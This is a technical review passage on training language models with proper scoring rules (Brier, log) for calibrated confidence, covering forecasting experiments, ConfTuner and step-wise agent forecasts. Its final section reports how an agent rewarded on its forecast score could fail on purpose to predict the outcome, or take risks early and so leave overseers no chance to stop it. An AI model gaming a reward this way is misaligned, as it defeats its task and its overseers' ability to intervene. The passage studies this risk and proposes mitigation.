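Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons, and Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate three of those reasons. The model, which Satopää and colleagues published in 2021, treats each forecast as the result of a normally distributed signal. Bias is how far the signal is too high or too low on average. Information is how closely the signal tracks the outcome, and noise is variation in the signal that is unrelated to the outcome.

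The table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement over the base model, as a percentage of the base model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the component made the score worse.

| Reward in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
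| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias was the largest source of improvement for every model. The trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the base model, which suits questions that usually resolve as "no". Otherwise, log training mainly made forecasts less noisy, while Brier training mainly made them more informative. The three-seed repeat showed the same difference. The estimated probability that the Brier-trained models had more information was above 99.9 percent, as was the probability that the log-trained models had less noise. These estimates assume that the statistical model is correct, and they are based on only three runs per rule.

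Combining several forecasts of the same question reduces noise, so it should help the Brier-trained model more if that model's forecasts are noisier. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. With medians, the Brier-trained model was slightly better even on the log score (0.5029 against 0.5050). These figures come from the main experiment, which had one run per rule. If they hold up, log training would suit developers who ask for one forecast per question, and Brier training would suit those who can combine several.

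Differences in reasoning length could explain part of the pattern. The two models with the largest gains in information, trained on Brier and Beta(8,8), also wrote the longest responses. The Brier-trained model used more than twice as many tokens as the log-trained one, so it may have extracted more from the articles because it reasoned for longer. The rewards had no term for length, and one run per rule is too few to tell whether the scoring rules or chance caused these differences.

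### Training the confidence token directly

Reinforcement learning estimates the effect of a scoring rule from a few sampled reports. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling the confidence. Their model first answers a question. When it is about to state a confidence from 0 to 100 percent, the method reads off the probability q_i that it will state each number i. The loss is the average Brier score over all 101 numbers:

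Σ q_i · (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to output a confidence of 20 or 80 percent, its loss is 0.34. Always outputting 50 percent would give a loss of 0.25. The loss equals the Brier score of the average confidence plus the variance of the confidence values, so training pushes the model toward a single value. Li and colleagues prove that the best policy is always to output the value closest to the true chance of being right.

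That result depends on the Brier score's symmetry. If the true chance is 0.4 percent, the closest whole percentage is 0, but under the log score the model should say 1 percent, because the penalty for saying 0 is infinite if the event happens.

The updates resemble those in the forecasting experiment. The model's preference for each number changes in proportion to q_i times the difference between that number's reward and the average reward. This difference is the group-relative advantage, computed over every possible report weighted by its probability instead of over a sample, so it has no sampling error.

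Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested them on five datasets, four of which were not used in training. The table gives averages over all five.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

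For Llama, training the whole model worked somewhat better than training a separate linear classifier on its internal state, which achieved an ECE of 0.131 at best. Asking for the confidence before the answer instead of after raised the ECE to 0.177, so some useful information appears only once the model has written its answer.

Although the loss scores only the confidence, accuracy changed too. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 percentage points for all three models. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Ministral's accuracy rose by 5 points.

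The experiments compare ConfTuner, which uses a Brier loss, with other ways of improving stated confidence, but not with a version that uses a log loss. They therefore show that a Brier loss can work with little data, but not that it works better than a log loss.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) directly compares an ordinary correctness reward with the Brier score in a related setting. Its method takes the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers after it has written its reasoning, and trains them with a proper score. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, models trained with the correctness reward gave at least 99 percent confidence to 61 to 69 percent of their wrong answers. Models trained with the Brier score did so for about 1 percent or less.

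On one task with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the probabilities trained with the Brier score also clustered near 0 and 1. Training with the log score reduced this clustering and gave better results. This fits the calculations for reward models, where the Brier score's gradient almost vanishes on a confident mistake but the log score's does not. However, this was only one task, and the Brier score worked well on the others.

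### Agents that forecast at every step

An agent that works through a task in many steps can forecast its chance of eventual success at each one. Raghu and colleagues score the whole series by adding up the scores of the individual forecasts:

total = Σ w_t · S(F_t, Y),

where F_t is the forecast at step t, Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and w_t is a positive weight chosen in advance. By default, earlier steps get larger weights, because an early warning leaves more time to step in. If S is strictly proper, the total is too, and the agent does best by reporting its true chance of success at every step.

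Scoring only the average of the forecasts would lose this property. Suppose an agent's true chance is 50 percent at the first step and either 70 or 30 percent at the second. Honest forecasts average 60 or 40 percent. If the agent exaggerates its second forecast to 90 or 10 percent, the average becomes 70 or 30 percent, and its expected Brier score improves by 0.01.

In 201 completed attempts at customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench, the agent mostly stated 90 to 100 percent confidence but succeeded 44 percent of the time. Raghu and colleagues then recalibrated its forecasts to between 33 and 47 percent.

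| | Log score | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 6.351 | 0.543 | 0.623 |
| After recalibration | 0.679 | 0.243 | 0.611 |
| Always the base rate | 0.687 | 0.247 | 0.500 |

Recalibration hardly changed AUC, although the original forecasts would have misled anyone who used them to decide when to take over from the agent. Both proper scores reveal the problem. The log score depends heavily on the clipping limit, which was one in a million here, so a wrong forecast of 100 percent scored 13.8, twice the maximum in the news experiment. After recalibration, the forecasts were barely better than the base rate on either score, so the agent's original confidence contained little information.

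Unfinished tasks make it less clear what a model should forecast. If an evaluator counts every task that hits the step limit as a failure, the best forecast is the chance of succeeding within the limit, which may be what a user wants to know. That chance can be far lower than the chance of succeeding eventually. Raghu and colleagues took 87 HotpotQA tasks that had run out of steps and resumed each one several times. The agent then succeeded 24 percent of the time on average.

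They also warn against using the score as the agent's own reward. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the agent's behavior is fixed, but an agent that learns from the score can change which situations it gets into. It could fail on purpose and predict the failure, as in the experiments with deliberately wrong answers, or it could distort its behavior without failing more often.

Suppose a ten-step task depends on one risky action with a 50 percent chance of success, and the agent honestly forecasts whether the task will succeed before each step. If it takes the risk at the last step, all ten forecasts are 50 percent and its average Brier score is 0.25. If it takes the risk at the first step, it knows the outcome for the other nine forecasts and its average score is 0.025. Rewarding lower Brier scores would train the agent to take risks early, even where waiting would give someone a chance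 to stop the agent.

Raghu and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to train a separate confidence predictor while the agent's behavior stays fixed. If a developer later retrains the agent, the predictor will face different situations and may need retraining too.
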